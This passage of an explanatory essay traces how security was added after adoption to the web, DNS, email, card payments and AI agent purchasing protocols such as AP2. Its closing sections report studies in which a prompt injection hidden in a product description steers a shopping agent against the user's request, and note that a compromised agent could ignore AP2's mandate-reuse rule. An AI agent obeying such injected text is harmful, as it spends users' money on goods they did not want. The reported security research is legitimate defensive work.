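Several of FIPA's ideas have reappeared in protocols for agents built on language models. *LAP* (2026), which proposes a protocol between agents and laboratory instruments, calls FIPA's contract net and its separation of message type from content "direct conceptual ancestors" of how A2A tracks tasks. A2A's Agent Cards, files in which agents describe what they can do, are a looser counterpart to FIPA's directory. These similarities do not show that A2A's designers borrowed from FIPA, since any system for delegating work needs a way to offer it, accept it and report the result.

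Recent papers on agent protocols often cite FIPA. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) names KQML and FIPA's language as the well-known examples from before language models. *Coral Protocol* (2025), which describes a new protocol, credits them with establishing structured dialogue between agents, but reports that developers now often prefer lightweight data formats or natural language. MCP's specification credits a different predecessor, the Language Server Protocol, which connects code editors to programming tools.

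MCP and A2A did not bring back FIPA's formal definitions. *From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) describes the two protocols as reversing FIPA's choices. They give up formal precision for ordinary web technology, and a language model interprets the descriptions of what a tool or agent can do. This removes much of the work that made FIPA burdensome, since two companies no longer have to agree on a logical vocabulary before their agents can communicate.

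It also leaves a gap that FIPA had tried to close. In an example from *A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025), a travel agent asks a booking agent for a flight to "New York". The message can be correctly formed even if the two agents understand the destination, or what a booking requires, differently. The paper makes the same criticism of FIPA, whose ontology field could name a shared vocabulary but could not ensure that both programs used it the same way.

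Some researchers from FIPA's era want to fix the definitions rather than drop them. In July 2025 the computer scientist Amit Chopra wrote to a W3C mailing list that the meanings KQML and FIPA gave to messages were "ill-conceived", and recommended newer work on interaction between agents. He cited Singh's 1998 criticism and urged the group not to repeat past mistakes.

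## HTTPS, DNSSEC and email authentication: security added after adoption

FIPA's messages named a sender but included no proof of who had sent them. The web, email and DNS, the internet's address book, started out with the same weakness. They reached billions of people, so engineers had to add security while everyone kept using the insecure versions. HTTPS now protects almost all web browsing. DNSSEC, which adds signatures to DNS records, still protects only a small share of lookups after more than 20 years. Email authentication had spread slowly for over a decade when Google and Yahoo began requiring it of bulk senders in 2024.

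### How the web became encrypted

When a browser loads a page over plain HTTP, every network that carries the page can read or change it. The operator of a café's wireless network could copy a password or insert malicious code into a news article. With HTTPS, the site presents an X.509 certificate, in which an organization called a certificate authority confirms which cryptographic key belongs to the site's name. The site proves that it holds the key, and the browser and the site agree on a secret that they use to encrypt the rest of the traffic and detect changes to it.

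HTTPS protects the connection and identifies the domain name at the other end, but it does not show whether the owner of that name is honest. A fraudster who registers a name resembling a bank's can get a valid certificate for it, and the browser will then send the victim's password to the fraudster over an encrypted connection.

Netscape, which made an early browser, released the encryption behind HTTPS in 1995, and online shops adopted it because the card networks required it. Most other sites went without it for the next 20 years. To use it, their owners had to buy a certificate, install it by hand and repeat both steps before it expired. If they forgot, visitors saw a full-page error, but browsers showed no warning for sites without encryption. Encryption mostly benefited visitors, and few of them checked for it.

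Google publishes the share of page loads in its Chrome browser that use HTTPS. In *HTTPS by default* (2025), Thompson, Acer and colleagues, who work on Chrome's security, report that this share rose from between 30 and 45 percent in 2015, depending on the platform, to between 95 and 99 percent by around 2020.

Much of the cost disappeared in December 2015, when the nonprofit certificate authority Let's Encrypt opened to the public, offering free certificates issued by software. A program on the server for example.com requests a certificate, and Let's Encrypt sends back a random string, which the program puts at an agreed address on the site. Let's Encrypt then fetches that address from outside. If the string is there, the requester controls the site, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate. Its standard certificates last 90 days, so the program repeats the exchange regularly to renew them.

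Browser makers meanwhile gave site owners reasons to want encryption. They offered new features, such as working offline and sending notifications, only to pages loaded over HTTPS. In 2016 Chrome stopped giving a user's location to unencrypted pages. All the major browsers supported HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's protocol, only over encrypted connections. Ozment and Schechter had described this kind of bundling.

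In January 2017, Chrome also began to label unencrypted pages "Not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all HTTP pages.

These changes came within about three years of one another, so the page-load figures cannot show how much each one contributed. Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance in 2013 had also already made many large websites keener on encryption. The changes probably depended on each other. Free certificates alone gave the owner of a small blog little reason to act, and browser makers would have had trouble defending the warnings if sites had to pay to avoid them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, helped found Let's Encrypt, and Google became a sponsor, so the companies that could penalize sites for not adopting HTTPS were also helping to fund free certificates.

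Browser makers can discipline certificate authorities too, because each browser has a list of the authorities it trusts. In 2018 Chrome and Firefox stopped trusting certificates from Symantec, until then one of the largest sellers, after it issued certificates improperly.

### The last few percent

The HTTPS share in Chrome has barely moved since 2020. Much of the remaining HTTP traffic goes to private addresses such as 192.168.0.1, which many home routers use. No authority can certify who owns such an address, because no single person does. When Thompson and colleagues excluded private addresses, the HTTPS share rose from 84 to nearly 97 percent on Linux and from 95 to 98 percent on Windows, and it exceeded 99 percent on Android and Mac.

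The remaining unencrypted public traffic matters more than its size suggests, because an attacker needs only one unencrypted page load to send a browser to a harmful site. Many sites still used HTTP only to forward visitors to their HTTPS address, the weakness that Ozment and Schechter had described in 2006. DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* that a "Not secure" label does not help in that case because the forwarding happens too quickly for the label to appear, and that even on a page that stays open, the label appears after the connection has exposed the user.

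In October 2026, Google made Chrome ask users' permission by default before opening a public site without HTTPS. In an earlier trial on a small percentage of users, the median user saw fewer than one warning a week, and 95 percent saw fewer than three. Chrome also does not repeatedly warn people about an insecure site they visit regularly. Google could make HTTP inconvenient because most sites had already moved to HTTPS. In 2015, when more than half of page loads used HTTP, the same setting would have interrupted people all day, and many would have learned to click through the warnings or changed browsers.

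### How DNSSEC works

The Domain Name System (DNS) turns a name such as example.de into the numerical address of a server. A user's device normally asks a resolver, which is a server run by an internet provider or a company such as Google or Cloudflare. The resolver collects the answer from the servers responsible for each part of the name. In the original system, resolvers could not reliably tell a genuine answer from a forged one, which could send the user to an attacker's server.

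DNSSEC attaches a signature to each set of records. Neuteboom, Elmerot and Worsley (2026), in *When DNSSEC goes wrong*, describe the chain that lets a resolver trust those signatures. For example.de it works like this:

1. The resolver's software comes with the public key of the root, the top level of the system.
2. The root publishes a signed fingerprint of the key that belongs to .de. The resolver fetches the .de key and checks that it matches.
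3. The .de registry publishes a signed fingerprint of the key that belongs to example.de, and the resolver checks that key in the same way.
4. The resolver uses the example.de key to check the signature on the address.

If example.de has not adopted DNSSEC, the .de servers return a signed statement that they hold no fingerprint for it. This solves the problem Bob had with unsigned email, because a resolver can tell a domain that never adopted signatures from one whose signatures an attacker has removed. But even .de domains without DNSSEC then depend on .de's signatures being correct.

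### Waiting for the other side

*Towards an industry best practice for DNSSEC automation* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific internet address registry APNIC, reports that in 2025 about 36 percent of users' queries went through a resolver that checked signatures, and about 7 percent of domains had a complete chain of signatures to check. CircleID, an internet infrastructure trade site, pointed out in 2026 that people often quote the higher figure as DNSSEC's adoption rate, although it mostly reflects which resolver an internet provider uses.

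A domain owner who signs today therefore protects roughly 36 percent of visitors, and an internet provider that starts checking protects its customers on 7 percent of domains. If users and domains were evenly mixed, about 2.5 percent of lookups would be protected (0.36 × 0.07). TechnologyChecker's *DNSSEC Adoption Q3 2026* (2026), which uses Cloudflare data, found that only 0.57 percent of queries were validated end to end, although 9.9 percent were for signed domains.

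Some countries have only part of DNSSEC in place. CircleID's *DNSSEC in Ghana* reports that resolvers can check signatures for about 99 percent of measured users there, but the registry has not signed .gh. In Pakistan the registry has signed .pk, but a CircleID scan of 158,561 .pk domains in October 2026 found only one that validated. Another 1,230 had signatures, but the registry held no fingerprints of their keys, so resolvers could not trust them.

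HTTPS has also removed much of the reason to sign DNS records. An attacker who forges a DNS answer can send a browser to the wrong server, but that server will not have a certificate for the real name, and the browser will show an error. DNSSEC still protects against some attacks that HTTPS does not prevent. For example, an attacker who could forge the DNS answers a certificate authority receives might get a certificate for someone else's site. But the owner of an ordinary website can reasonably think HTTPS has dealt with the problem.

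The registries with higher DNSSEC adoption made signing cheaper or easier. About 60 percent of .nl domains had DNSSEC in 2023, after the Dutch registry offered financial incentives, and CircleID (2023) reported rates above 50 percent for the Czech, Norwegian and Swedish registries. Several registries, including the Czech and Swedish ones, also automate the transfer of a new key's fingerprint from the domain owner to the registry. Registries for generic endings such as .com cannot do this without approval from ICANN, the organization that coordinates the domain name system. There are 159.4 million .com domains, 42 percent of the world's total, and only about 7 million were signed in 2023.

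DNSSEC signing is still growing. Verisign (2026), which runs .com, reported at an ICANN meeting that the system held 795,410 more fingerprints at the end of February 2026 than in early October 2025. At that pace, the signed share of the world's domains would rise by about half a percentage point a year.

### What a DNSSEC mistake costs

On 5 May 2026 DENIC, the registry that runs .de, made a routine change of signing key. DENIC's *Final Report* (2026) traces the invalid signatures that followed to a fault in its own software. The program should have created one key and copied it to the three secure devices that sign records. Instead it created a different key on each device and gave all three keys the same identifying number. DENIC published only one of them, so only about a third of its signatures could be verified. The fault could not show up in testing because the test system had only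 one device. DENIC's monitoring tools detected the bad signatures, but the company mishandled the alerts.

For about three hours, resolvers that checked signatures did not resolve many .de names. IANIX's *de DNSSEC Outage* (2026) recorded that domains that had never used DNSSEC, including amazon.de and spiegel.de, also failed because these resolvers could not verify the signed statement that the domains had no key. Resolvers that did not check signatures worked normally throughout.

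Cloudflare ended the outage for its own users by setting its resolver to treat all of .de as unsigned. Neuteboom and colleagues, of Cloudflare, acknowledge that this left .de names open to real forgeries. They considered the risk acceptable because the fault was public and no user would prefer an error to an unchecked address. They also argue, fairly, that one registry's mistake doesn't make the technology a failure. But the incident helps explain why a provider might not check signatures, since customers of providers that didn't check them never noticed the problem.

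A change that goes well overall can still break some systems. In October 2026 ICANN replaced the root's main key for only the second time. The German newsletter Domain Brief, in *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, found no major disruption. But an administrator reported that mail servers on older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer look up signed domains, which left email undelivered, and a user found that a home router recognized only the old key.

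### Routing security moved faster

The networks that make up the internet use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell each other which blocks of addresses they can reach. BGP itself does not stop a network from announcing a block that belongs to someone else, by mistake or to intercept traffic. The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of a block publish a signed record that names the network allowed to announce it, and other networks can drop announcements that contradict the record. The regional registries began offering this service in 2011, the year after engineers signed the DNS root.

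By May 2024 these records covered most IPv4 routes, according to NIST data cited in *RPKI ROV Deployment Reaches Major Milestone* (Madory, 2024). Early in 2026, *Routing security in APAC* (APNIC, 2026) reported that 60.3 percent of routes worldwide matched a record, 37.7 percent had no record and 2.0 percent contradicted one. *RPKI Covers 67% of Routes* (Ipregistry, 2026) reports a separate count by the network operator Hurricane Electric, which found records for 67.4 percent of 1.58 million announced blocks on 29 June 2026.

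An RPKI record, like a DNSSEC one, does little until other networks act on it. But a large carrier that drops invalid routes also protects the smaller networks that send traffic through it. Deutsche Telekom and Bell Canada were already doing this when Sparkle, another global carrier, joined them in February 2026. Carriers can drop routes that contradict a record without cutting off networks that have not adopted RPKI, because they still accept routes with no record. Operators also have a selfish reason to take part, because other networks' typing errors can knock them offline.

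Signing is also easier to organize. There are far fewer address holders than domain owners, and most can create records through their registry's website without managing keys themselves, so coverage can jump when a country's large networks decide to sign. APNIC's *Securing Indonesia's Internet* (2025) reports a rise from 66 to 90.6 percent in three months, and Kentik's *China Rolls out the ROAs* describes a rise from 4 to 81 percent within months.

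RPKI was adopted quickly partly because it verifies only which network a route claims to start from. An attacker can still announce a false path that ends at the right network. A newer kind of record helps detect false paths, but APNIC (2026) found that only about 0.5 percent of networks had one at the start of 2026.

### One forged email

SMTP, the protocol that carries mail between servers, lets a sender write any address in the "From" line. Suppose a criminal sends an invoice that appears to come from billing@shop.example. Each message also has a return address for error notices, which recipients rarely see, and the criminal sets it to an address at criminal.example. Three checks apply when the message arrives.

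The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) lets a domain owner publish in the DNS a list of the servers allowed to send the domain's mail. The receiving server checks the list for the domain in the return address. If a criminal sends a message with a return address at their own domain, criminal.example, and has included the sending server in that domain's list, the message passes.

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) adds a signature to the message and names the domain that signed it. The receiver checks the signature with that domain's public key, which it gets from the DNS. The criminal signed as criminal.example, so the signature is valid and the message passes this check too.

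Both results are correct, but neither shows whether shop.example sent the message. Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance (DMARC) requires at least one of the domains that passed to match the domain in the "From" line. Neither does here, so the message fails, and the receiver looks up the DMARC policy that shop.example has published. With the policy "none", shop.example asks for no special treatment. With "quarantine", it asks the receiver to treat the message as suspicious, usually by putting it in the spam folder, and with "reject", it asks the receiver to refuse the message.

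By publishing a "reject" policy, the shop in effect states publicly that it authenticates all its mail, which is what Bob needed to know about Alice. A "none" policy leaves him no better off than before. No policy would help him if the criminal registered shop-billing.example and properly authenticated the invoice from that domain.

### A decade of weak adoption

Strict policies can also block genuine mail. A company has to find every service that sends mail on its behalf, such as its newsletter and payroll providers, before it can safely ask receivers to reject mail that fails the checks. Forwarding often breaks SPF, because the forwarder's server is not on the original domain's list, and a mailing list that adds a footer breaks the DKIM signature. In April 2014 Yahoo published a "reject" policy for its own addresses, and messages that Yahoo users posted to mailing lists bounced across the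 internet.

*Lazy Gatekeepers* (2025), a study of SPF settings, compares earlier surveys of the million most popular websites. In those surveys, SPF adoption rose from 36.7 percent in 2014 to 73.6 percent in 2020, and DMARC adoption rose from 0.5 percent in 2014 to 5.1 percent in 2018.

A government requirement worked much better where the government had authority. In 2017 the United States ordered its civilian federal agencies to adopt all three checks and move to a "reject" policy within a year. According to *The Coverage Gap* (2026), the share of those agencies with DMARC rose from about 14 percent to over 91 percent in 18 months. Compliance was also easier to verify than under GOSIP, because anyone can look up an agency's DMARC policy.

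### The bulk-sender rules

In October 2023, Google announced that from February 2024 anyone who sent 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses would have to authenticate them, make it easy to unsubscribe and keep spam complaints low (Kumaran, 2023, *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*). These senders also had to publish a DMARC policy, though a policy of "none" was enough. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft followed in 2025. In November 2025, Google began to increase temporary and permanent rejections of mail that did not comply, according to its *Email sender guidelines FAQ*.

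Google reported that Gmail users received 65 percent fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* repeats those figures and adds that 2.5 million domains published new authentication records in the first 60 days of the year. Valimail sells email authentication services, and Google was reporting on its own policy, but the DNS records are public and other counts also show a jump. Among the 1.8 million most visited domains, the number with a valid DMARC record rose from 523,921 in 2023 to 858,782 in 2025, then to only 937,931 in early 2026, according to DMARC Report (2026).

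The share of domains with a DMARC record depends heavily on which domains a survey includes, because popular sites adopt it more often. *What 99,300 Domains Reveal About Email Authentication and DNS Resilience* (Chenard, 2026) found records on 58.1 percent of the top domains in August 2026. The early 2026 count above is 52 percent of 1.8 million domains. DMARCguard (2026) found 30.4 percent among 5.5 million domains and cites another company's figure of 14.9 percent among 73.3 million.

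Senders did what the rule required and often no more. In *Two Providers, a Stubborn Plateau and a Very Long Tail*, Berezin (2026) examined the million most popular domains in July 2026 and found that only 46.9 percent of those with a DMARC record fully applied a "quarantine" or "reject" policy, slightly less than a month earlier. The most common record, identical on 58,064 domains, contains only the minimum text and the policy "none". It gives no address for reports of failed messages, which an owner would need to move safely to a stricter policy. Among the more popular domains that Chenard studied, the enforcing share was higher, at 64 percent.

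It is harder to tell whether people receive fewer scams as a result. Wen (2024) reported in *Email scams surge over the holiday* that Gmail users flagged 35 percent fewer scams in the first month of the 2024 holiday season than a year earlier. But Google also introduced new AI filters that year, and Wen credits the improvement to Gmail's new security features generally.

### The price of depending on large mail providers

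Google and Microsoft now have great influence over who can send email. Berezin found that in July 2026 they handled incoming mail for 38.6 percent of popular domains that accept email. The share of domains running their own mail server had fallen from 44.6 percent in 2016 to 22.4 percent. Most of that decline probably has other causes, since businesses were moving to hosted services long before 2024. But the trend strengthens any rule the two companies make, and Berezin notes that a new independent server now has trouble getting its mail accepted.

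Organizations that use these providers may also give up the decision about which messages reach their users. *Heads in the Clouds* (2021), a study of universities that moved to cloud services, observed that strict filtering by the big providers can block legitimate messages to staff and students. The loss is hard to measure because the intended recipients do not know what they missed. The sender may get an error notice if a message is rejected, but usually gets none if it goes to a spam folder.

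### Why the three turned out differently

A site that adopts HTTPS protects its visitors at once, because every browser already supports it and no other site has to do anything. The owner of a domain with a strict DMARC policy benefits almost as quickly, because a few companies that check such policies handle much of the world's mail. The owner of a domain with DNSSEC has to wait for many internet providers to check its signatures, and has little influence over any of them.

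Pressure to adopt also came from companies that could refuse a connection or message while the party that had not adopted bore most of the loss. Gmail has more than 2.5 billion users, and a company that sends them newsletters needs Gmail more than Gmail needs the newsletters. A site that triggers Chrome's warning may lose visitors, while the visitors lose little because most other sites are fine. But if a DNS resolver refused unsigned domains, its users would lose access to 93 percent of the world's domain names and switch to a resolver that accepted them. When an agent protocol adds security late, as MCP did, adoption of the security features depends largely on whether some company can turn away insecure agents or servers without driving off its own customers.

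HTTPS, email authentication and DNSSEC also present failures differently. Chrome warns users that the site lacks a secure connection and offers a button to continue. When Gmail rejects a message, the sender gets the error notice and can correct the settings. A failed DNSSEC check makes the website appear to be down. If the site loads on a friend's connection, where the provider doesn't check signatures, the user will probably blame their own provider, and that provider's quickest remedy is to stop checking.

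## Card payments: from SET to signed mandates for agents

Google got bulk senders to authenticate their mail by rejecting messages that did not comply. Visa and Mastercard set the rules on who bears the loss from a fraudulent payment, so they can promote a security standard by shifting that loss onto whoever has not adopted it. For thirty years they have tried to give online shops proof that a cardholder authorized a purchase. Shops and buyers ignored their first standard, and their second spread widely although it was less secure. Since 2025 the card networks and several technology companies have been working on a third kind of proof, for purchases that AI agents make.

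### How SET worked

In February 1996, after working on rival designs, Visa and Mastercard called for a common way to secure card payments on the internet. IBM, Microsoft, Netscape and others helped write Secure Electronic Transaction (SET). *The SET Standard & E-Commerce* (Stallings, 2000) describes how SET added proof of identity to the existing card system. The buyer's bank checked the buyer's identity and issued an X.509 certificate that tied a cryptographic key to the card account. The shop needed two certificates, one for signing messages and one for exchanging encryption keys.

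SET's designers also wanted to hide the card number from the shop and the order from the bank, since neither needed that information. But if the customer signed the order and the payment details separately, a dishonest shop could match a payment to the wrong order. If a customer had signed orders for a $400 camera and for $400 of non-refundable concert tickets, the shop could claim that the payment for the camera was for the tickets.

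SET prevented this with a "dual signature":

DS = Sign(H(H(PI) ‖ H(OI)))

PI is the payment information and OI is the order information, which contains a reference to the order the buyer and the shop have agreed on. H is a hash function, which turns a message into a short fingerprint that practically no other message shares. The buyer's software hashes PI and OI separately, joins the two fingerprints (‖), hashes the result and signs that final fingerprint with the buyer's private key.

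The shop receives the order, the signature and the fingerprint of the payment information. It computes the order's fingerprint, joins it to the payment fingerprint, hashes the result and checks that the signature matches. The bank does the same with the payment information and the order's fingerprint. If the shop replaces the camera with the tickets, the fingerprints no longer match. Each party can prove that the order and the payment belong together without seeing the other's part.

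The proof was weak on the buyer's side because the private key was stored on a home computer behind a password. A valid signature showed that someone had used the key, but that person might not have been the cardholder.

### Why shops stayed with SSL

Web browsers already included SSL, the encryption behind HTTPS, so a buyer could type a card number into a shop's page without installing anything. The shop could still read and store the number, and it had no proof that the buyer owned the card.

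SET required much more of everyone. Jarupunphol and Mitchell's *The Future of SET* explains that buyers had to install a digital wallet, create a pair of keys and get a certificate from their bank, and could then shop only from the computer they had set up. Shops had to buy special software and connect it to their ordering systems, and the specification ran to nearly 1,000 pages. The Australian bank Westpac found that downloading certificates "wasn't a friendly or a trust-building experience", according to Computerworld's *Get ready, SET, wait*.

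The card networks did try to get SET adopted. Datamation's *On your mark, get SET, wait!* counted 82 Mastercard pilots in 32 countries, including one in the US with 100,000 cardholders. A Visa executive told the magazine that the company's expectations had been unrealistic. eWeek's *Dueling Payment Systems* (2001) reports that SET faded in late 1998 and that Visa and Mastercard, by then rivals again, agreed on little except that it had failed. In November 2000, Stallings still expected SET to become the standard because both companies supported it.

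One common explanation is that shops accepted SSL because existing rules already spread the cost of fraud. The evidence is mixed. Jarupunphol and Mitchell say that shops paid for chargebacks, in which a bank takes back the money for a disputed sale. But an IBM manager quoted in American Banker's *Internet envisioning growth stressing security* said that card-issuing banks had until recently borne much of the cost. Online sales were then 2 percent of Visa's volume and up to 50 percent of its disputes, so whoever was paying had good reason to want better proof that buyers had authorized their purchases. The card system already protected buyers from most fraud, so they had the least to gain from SET, though they faced the most tedious installation work.

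The card networks offered shops relief from chargebacks on SET purchases, which they treated as if the card had been present in the shop. But this covered only sales to customers who had the wallet. Suppose a shop lost $10,000 a month to chargebacks and 2 percent of its customers had the wallet. If fraud were spread evenly, SET would save the shop $200 a month. It would probably save less, because a thief with a stolen card number would use the ordinary checkout. To force thieves to use SET, the shop would have had to turn away the other 98 percent of its customers, which is the same choice Bob faced with unsigned email.

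Interest in SET revived when thieves stole card numbers from several online shops. SET would have helped, since thieves cannot steal card numbers from a shop that never receives them. Visa and Mastercard reported a surge of inquiries, according to American Banker's *Set Protocol Gets 2d Look After Wave Of Web Breaches*, but these did not lead to wide use.

### Moving the loss with 3-D Secure

In 2001 Visa introduced Verified by Visa, based on a protocol called 3-D Secure. During an online purchase, the buyer's bank asked for a password and told the shop whether it was correct. Buyers did not have to install anything. Visa announced that shops would not be liable for purchases made through the service. Mastercard's competing system also used a password but required buyers to download a small program. Mastercard later adopted 3-D Secure under the name SecureCode.

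By 2010 Verified by Visa alone had 250 million users. Murdoch and Anderson argued in *Verified by Visa and MasterCard SecureCode* that it had spread despite poor technology because it "got the economics right" for banks and shops. Shops got protection from disputes, and banks could pass the risk on to their customers through new terms and conditions. The Royal Bank of Scotland's terms, for instance, made customers financially responsible for all uses of the service.

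The comparison between SET and 3-D Secure suggests that protecting shops from liability for disputed sales was not enough to get a standard adopted. Both standards offered that protection, but 3-D Secure also let a bank sign up a customer in the middle of a purchase, so a shop that adopted it soon had many buyers who could use it.

Easy enrollment weakened the proof that the person choosing a password was the cardholder, since some banks accepted a date of birth as evidence. The password form appeared inside the shop's page without an address bar, so buyers could not easily see who was asking for the password. When one of the two researchers first encountered the form, he traced it to an unfamiliar domain and called his bank, which wrongly told him that it was a phishing site. 3-D Secure also lacked SET's privacy, because a bank had to receive a description of the purchase in order to show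 it to the customer.

Murdoch and Anderson wanted regulators to intervene for consumers, and to let banks shift liability only if customers could see and approve the amount and the payee. The European Union later boosted adoption of 3-D Secure by requiring two-factor checks on many electronic payments from September 2019. Several countries delayed enforcement, but 3-D Secure became the usual way to perform these checks for online card purchases.

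### Chip cards and fraud that moved online

Britain introduced chip cards between 2003 and about 2006. A chip is much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe, and counterfeiting fell until criminals learned to use copied cards abroad. Fraud with lost and stolen cards also fell. But fraud in purchases made online, by phone or by post rose 118 percent from 2003 to 2008, when it reached £328.4 million, more than half of all British card fraud. Online shopping was also growing quickly, so chips were probably not the only cause, but Murdoch and Anderson consider them the main one.

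The United States moved to chips later, and the card networks pushed the change by shifting losses from counterfeit cards to the side that had not adopted chips. Before October 2015, the bank that issued a card usually bore the loss when a criminal used a counterfeit copy in a shop. After that date, the shop's side bore the loss if the bank had issued a chip card but the shop could only read the stripe. The bank still bore it if the shop had a chip reader, whether or not the card had a chip. Fuel stations had until April 2021 because their pumps were expensive to replace.

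The 2015 liability shift did not require shops to buy chip readers, and a small café with little fraud could reasonably accept the risk. But a shop that bought a reader escaped its new liability immediately, whether or not other shops had one. In terms of the earlier example, the rule made the standard more valuable to its first adopter. It did not cover online purchases, because a website that receives only a typed number cannot check the chip.

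### Five protocols for agents that buy

Both SET and 3-D Secure assume that a person is at the computer to enter a password. When an agent makes a purchase, the shop may not know whether a person has approved it, and the agent also looks a lot like the bots that shops block.

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, released the payment protocol x402 in May 2025. It is named after 402, a code that the web's protocol had long reserved for "payment required". An agent that requests a paid page or data service receives this code together with a price. It sends back a signed payment, typically in a stablecoin (a digital token pegged to a currency such as the dollar), and receives the page or data. This suits purchases of a fraction of a cent, which card fees would make uneconomical, but stablecoin transfers have no chargebacks.

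In September 2025 Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which uses mandates, cryptographically signed records of what a user has authorized an agent to buy. The same month, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets ChatGPT send a shop an order with a payment token that works only for that shop and up to a set amount. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October, approved agents sign their requests to a shop's website so the shop can tell approved agents from malicious bots. Google added the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) in January 2026.

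These protocols overlap less than one might expect from their number. *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant's agent ordering ingredients. It negotiates with suppliers' agents through A2A and reads the restaurant's inventory through MCP. UCP then structures the checkout, and AP2 carries the proof that someone authorized the purchase.

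Few people use any of this proof yet. OpenAI's protocol had the fastest start. It powered Instant Checkout, which let people buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT, with over a million Shopify shops due to follow, as Fortune's *OpenAI rolls out purchases direct from ChatGPT* (2025) reported at the launch. OpenAI withdrew the feature about five months later. According to Forkast, OpenAI told CNBC that the first version had not been flexible enough and that it would let merchants use their own checkouts. *Walmart drops OpenAI checkout and deploys Sparky on AI platforms* (Albu, 2026) reported that Walmart had offered about 200,000 products through Instant Checkout, and that shoppers completed purchases at roughly a third of the rate on Walmart's own site.

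AP2 has more institutional support. In April 2026 Google gave it to the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry group behind passkeys, and Mastercard contributed Verifiable Intent, a compatible way of recording what a cardholder told an agent to do. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the group that is turning both into standards. In August, Adams (2026, *Rain, Visa, Mastercard form agentic AI standards group*) reported that about two dozen firms had formed another alliance to standardize authorization for agents. A month later, Adams (2026, *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce*) reported that Visa and Mastercard were also working with Ant International, a Chinese-founded payments company, on a protocol for identifying agents.

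### One AP2 purchase

Suppose Maya asks a shopping agent to find basketball shoes for outdoor use. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the version released in April 2026, assigns the work to a shopping agent, a shop, the shop's payment processor, a "credential provider" such as a digital wallet, and a "trusted surface", a screen on which Maya gives her approval. If she stays for the whole purchase, it goes like this:

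1. The agent searches, talks to a shop and fills a cart with a $95 pair.
2. The shop creates a record of the cart and its price and signs it.
3. The agent picks one of Maya's payment options from the credential provider. It drafts a Checkout Mandate for the goods and a Payment Mandate for the money, and puts the fingerprint of the shop's signed record in both.
4. The trusted surface shows Maya what the mandates contain. When she approves, she signs them with her own key, or a company that operates the agent signs on her behalf.
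5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and issues a payment token for this purchase.
6. The agent gives the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the mandate matches the record it signed, then asks its payment processor to charge Maya.
7. The shop and the processor return signed receipts.

Like SET's dual signature, the shared fingerprint prevents anyone from attaching Maya's payment to a different cart and lets the payment side check the link without a list of the goods.

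If Maya would rather not wait, she can sign "open" mandates in advance. These contain limits, such as outdoor basketball shoes in her size for at most $120, and name the agent's public key. When the agent later finds a pair, it signs the final mandates with its own key. The shop and the credential provider check the purchase against her limits and would reject a $130 pair.

| Signed record | What it proves | What it does not prove |
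|---|---|---|
| Shop's checkout record | The shop offered these goods at this price | The description of the goods is accurate |
| Checkout Mandate | Maya authorized this cart, or the agent signed for it under her open mandate | She would have chosen it if the agent had shown her all the options fairly |
| Payment Mandate | The agent may pay this amount for this cart | The seller is honest |
| Open mandates | Maya set these limits and allowed this agent to act within them | The limits capture what she wanted |
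| Receipts | The shop and the processor accepted or rejected the mandates | The shoes arrived |

AP2's designers assume that the agent itself may be an attacker, perhaps because someone has manipulated it, so they require that the trusted surface not run on a language model and that ordinary code perform all the checks. But one rule relies on the agent's compliance. An agent may reuse an open mandate only after receiving a rejection for the first attempt, and a compromised agent could ignore this and approach two shops at once. Each shop sees only its own sale, so someone else, most likely the credential provider, would have to notice the second payment.

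### Deceiving the agent before anyone signs

The easiest way to attack such a purchase is to change what the agent puts in the cart. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) built a shopping agent on an early version of AP2 and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten trials with normal product descriptions, it ranked suitable products first. The researchers then hid an instruction to the agent in one product's description (prompt injection). The agent ranked that product first in all ten trials, clearly contradicting the user's request in six of them, and the mandates remained valid throughout.

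The experiment was small, used a 2025 model (Gemini 2.5 Flash) and had no defenses against the attack, so the success rate does not carry over to current products. In this version of the protocol, the user also approved the cart before paying. A user would notice a pair of sandals at that step, but not a pair of shoes that looked reasonable and were worse than others the agent had left out. A user who signs open mandates and leaves has even less chance to notice.

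In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) examined the April 2026 version more broadly. They listed 48 threats, rated eight of them high risk in at least one type of deployment, and demonstrated attacks that covered all eight. They built their own test system because no complete AP2 deployment was public. They assumed that the cryptography was sound and correctly implemented, but an attacker could still get a validly signed mandate for something the user did not want by manipulating product data, tool results or messages from other agents. Better signatures would not prevent this, because they protect the purchase only after the agent has put it together.

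### Is this SET again?

Buyers now have much of what SET asked them to install. Most phones can store a private key and use it after a fingerprint or face check, which is how passkeys work. If that is too much trouble, AP2 lets a trusted agent company sign for the user. This solves the enrollment problem, as 3-D Secure did, but the shop must then rely on the company's claim that the user approved the purchase.

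The companies building the new systems have also tried to spare shops integration work. In November 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (OpenAI, 2026) says that agents can pay without seeing the user's card details, that every purchase requires a security check, and that businesses can accept the payments with their existing systems. Some shops will still have to stop blocking agents and update their fraud filters to recognize them. The wallet was first offered to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, an expensive plan, so there is little evidence yet of how many people will use it.

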